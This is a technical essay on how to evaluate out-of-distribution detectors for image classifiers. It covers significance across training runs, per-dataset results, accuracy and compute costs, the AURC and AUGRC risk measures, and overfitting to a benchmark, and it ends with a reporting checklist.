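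The conclusion depends somewhat on the assumed 0.3. If LogitNorm varies by only 0.08 points and PixMix by 0.3, a gap this large would occur by chance in about 5% of comparisons, which is borderline. The calculation also covers only variation between training runs, so it doesn't measure whether the lead would hold on other unfamiliar images.

Single runs can still establish large differences. PixMix beat MSP by 6.2 points, about 15 times the standard deviation of the difference, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

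Averaging n runs of each method reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.3·√(2/n), or 0.24 points for three runs. A lead of 0.6 points would look convincing if we knew the standard deviation in advance. But researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs, and a standard t-test allows for that uncertainty. With three runs of each method, the lead would have to be about 0.7 points to be significant at the 5% level, and with four, about 0.5 points. When a lead is below the threshold, it is better to report a tie, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do with their groups of top detectors.

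### Several OOD sets, and accuracy

Mondal and colleagues' results for ReAct on CIFAR-100 show why one OOD set isn't enough. On Textures, tuning on noise gave an AUROC of 85.0%, compared with 81.6% for left-out classes. On CIFAR-10 images, which are much closer to the training data, left-out classes did better, with 78.2% compared with 69.8% for noise. Anyone who tested only on Textures would choose the wrong version for near-OOD detection. Results for each OOD set are therefore more useful than an average over all of them, provided that the images are free of the flaws found in several popular sets.

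AUROC also doesn't measure how accurately the classifier labels known images, and a training method can improve detection but lower that accuracy. In version 1.5, CSI had a near-OOD AUROC of 89.5% on CIFAR-10, 1.5 points higher than MSP on an ordinary classifier. But its classifier was 91.2% accurate, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy was 61.6%, almost 16 points below ordinary training. Most of the other training methods lowered accuracy by less than a point, but readers can tell which ones only if the accuracy appears next to the AUROC.

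### Comparing costs

Yang and colleagues timed each method on CIFAR-100 in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues later timed detectors on a batch of 200 ImageNet images. The table shows the results of both for three methods.

| Method | 2022 time on CIFAR-100 | Work included in 2022 | Later timing on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77 seconds | scoring | little more than the classifier alone |
| KNN | 85 seconds | scoring | far more than the classifier alone |
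| PixMix | 4,537 seconds | training and scoring | adds nothing to the cost of the chosen score |

In OpenOOD's 2022 results, PixMix took 53 times as long as KNN, but only PixMix's time includes training. The benchmark doesn't report a time for ordinary training, but the confidence branch method, which trains the same network with one small extra output, took 2,711 seconds. With about that much training time added, KNN would have taken roughly 2,800 seconds, and PixMix took about 1.6 times as long.

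For someone who has to train a classifier anyway, PixMix therefore adds about half an hour, and only once.

The later timings measure only how long a detector takes to score new images and exclude training. MSP, the maximum logit and ReAct were fast, while KNN, CIDER, ASH and rotation prediction were among the methods that can take orders of magnitude longer.

The 2022 and later timings can't be added together because they come from different networks, images and hardware. KNN took only 8 seconds longer than MSP on CIFAR-100 but was slow on ImageNet, probably because it had more stored data to search. ImageNet-1K has about 24 times as many training images as CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 produces four times as many features per image as a ResNet-18, so an exhaustive nearest-neighbour search takes about 100 times as much arithmetic per image. A fair comparison of computing requirements should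 list training time, scoring time and memory separately, all measured on the same task and machine.

### Should every wrong label count?

Jaeger and colleagues raise the more basic objection that researchers usually justify OOD detection as a way to catch classifiers' mistakes, but test only whether a detector can separate new classes from known ones. Suppose a classifier distinguishes apes from bears and labels a blurred photograph of an ape "bear". A detector usually scores better for accepting this image, because it shows a known class, even though the label is wrong.

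Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, instead counts every wrong label as a failure. Any label given to an image from a new class is therefore a failure, because none of the available labels is right. The tests include ordinary images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. Some of the data come from practical applications, such as wildlife cameras and tissue samples.

FD-Shifts scores detectors with a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of images that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted images that it labels incorrectly. The curve shows how risk changes as the threshold loosens and the system accepts more images. In the following invented example, a detector has sorted six images from least to most suspicious.

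| Next image accepted | Label | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | right | 1/6 | 0 |
| Ship | right | 2/6 | 0 |
| Apple (new class) | wrong | 3/6 | 1/3 |
| Dog | right | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| Cat, labelled "dog" | wrong | 5/6 | 2/5 |
| Clock (new class) | wrong | 6/6 | 3/6 |

The area under this curve, called AURC, summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains AURC as the average risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage. Here the six risks average 0.247.

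By this measure, none of the more elaborate methods in FD-Shifts beat MSP across the whole range of failures. MSP, or a version that averages MC-Dropout predictions, was the best or close to the best on all the ordinary test sets and all the shifts except new classes. On a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, MSP did better than the maximum logit on ordinary test images, with an AURC of 0.070 against 0.088. When the test added Tiny ImageNet images as new classes, the maximum logit did better, with 0.270 against 0.321.

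These opposite results support the main objection to FD-Shifts, that it combines two tasks. Finding unknown objects and finding the classifier's ordinary mistakes may need different scores, and a single number may not show which of the two a detector does well. Shafaei and colleagues deliberately keep the tasks apart and would allow a separate network for detection. Jaeger and colleagues partly concede the point when they test on new classes, where they leave out the known images that the classifier gets wrong because these would dilute the focus on new classes.

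The proportion of OOD images also affects AURC. If half the test images belong to new classes, at least half the predicted labels are wrong at full coverage, however good the detector is. AUROC doesn't depend on this proportion, so it is easier to compare between test sets.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) addresses another weakness of AURC, which is that mistakes the detector scores as very safe have too much influence on it. If the apple in the example moved from third place to first, AURC would double from 0.247 to 0.497, because the apple would then raise the risk at every level of coverage, especially where few images have been accepted. On CIFAR-10, one system got a better AURC than another that had both a more accurate classifier and a better ranking of its mistakes. A handful of high-confidence failures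 caused this, and many of those images were ambiguous or had wrong labels.

Traub and colleagues divide the number of accepted mistakes by all the images, not just the accepted ones, before averaging. Moving the apple then raises the result only from 0.194 to 0.250. For a large test set, their measure, AUGRC, equals

AUGRC = (1 − R)·a·(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

where a is the classifier's accuracy and R is the AUROC for separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On five of six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which of 13 scores were in the top three. The rankings in FD-Shifts therefore depend partly on its choice of measure.

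The formula also shows how AUGRC mixes accuracy and detection. A classifier with 80% accuracy and an R of 90% has an AUGRC of 0.036. One with 85% accuracy and an R of 85% gets 0.030, which is better, although its detector is worse at ranking mistakes. That ordering is right for someone who just wants fewer wrong labels to get through. But AUGRC is a poor measure of which detector best finds new classes, so a study of OOD detection should report AUROC for new classes and give a risk-based measure alongside it.

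### One standard benchmark

A shared benchmark solves many of these problems. Everyone uses the same images, the same split between tuning and testing, and the same code, so a researcher with a new detector doesn't have to reimplement 40 others. Errors such as the faulty outlier data of 2022 also become easier to find and to correct for every method at once.

Researchers can gradually fit their methods to the benchmark, even if nobody trains on the test images, by dropping ideas that score badly on the test set and publishing those that score well. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good versions of a detector on the test set, and chance variation has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest-scoring version will beat the average of the 20 by about 0.56 points, even though it is no better than the others. That gap is almost as large as PixMix's lead over LogitNorm. The same thing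 happens when 20 research groups each try one version and only the highest-scoring one gets attention.

The activation-based scores that do best on the original ResNet-50 may be a sign of this, as may KNN's loss of its lead on ImageNet. A standard benchmark is still much better than the inconsistent evaluations that Zhang and colleagues found, in which researchers could fit their methods to test sets they chose themselves. But gains of less than a point should count for little until they also appear on test images and classifiers that the method's inventors didn't have when they designed it.

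### A checklist

1. Run every score on the same classifiers, and give every training method the same augmentation and number of epochs.
2. Give each detector the same validation images and number of trials, and include a tuned baseline such as temperature scaling.
3. Keep the OOD classes for training, tuning and testing separate, and preferably take the tuning images from a different source.
4. Compute MSP with 64-bit numbers.
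5. Train each classifier at least three times, preferably more, and report the spread. Call differences within the noise ties.
6. Use several training recipes and more than one architecture.
7. Test on several clean OOD sets, both near and far, and show the result for each.
8. Report classification accuracy next to AUROC, and add a risk-based measure if the aim is to catch all wrong labels.
9. List training time, scoring time and memory separately.
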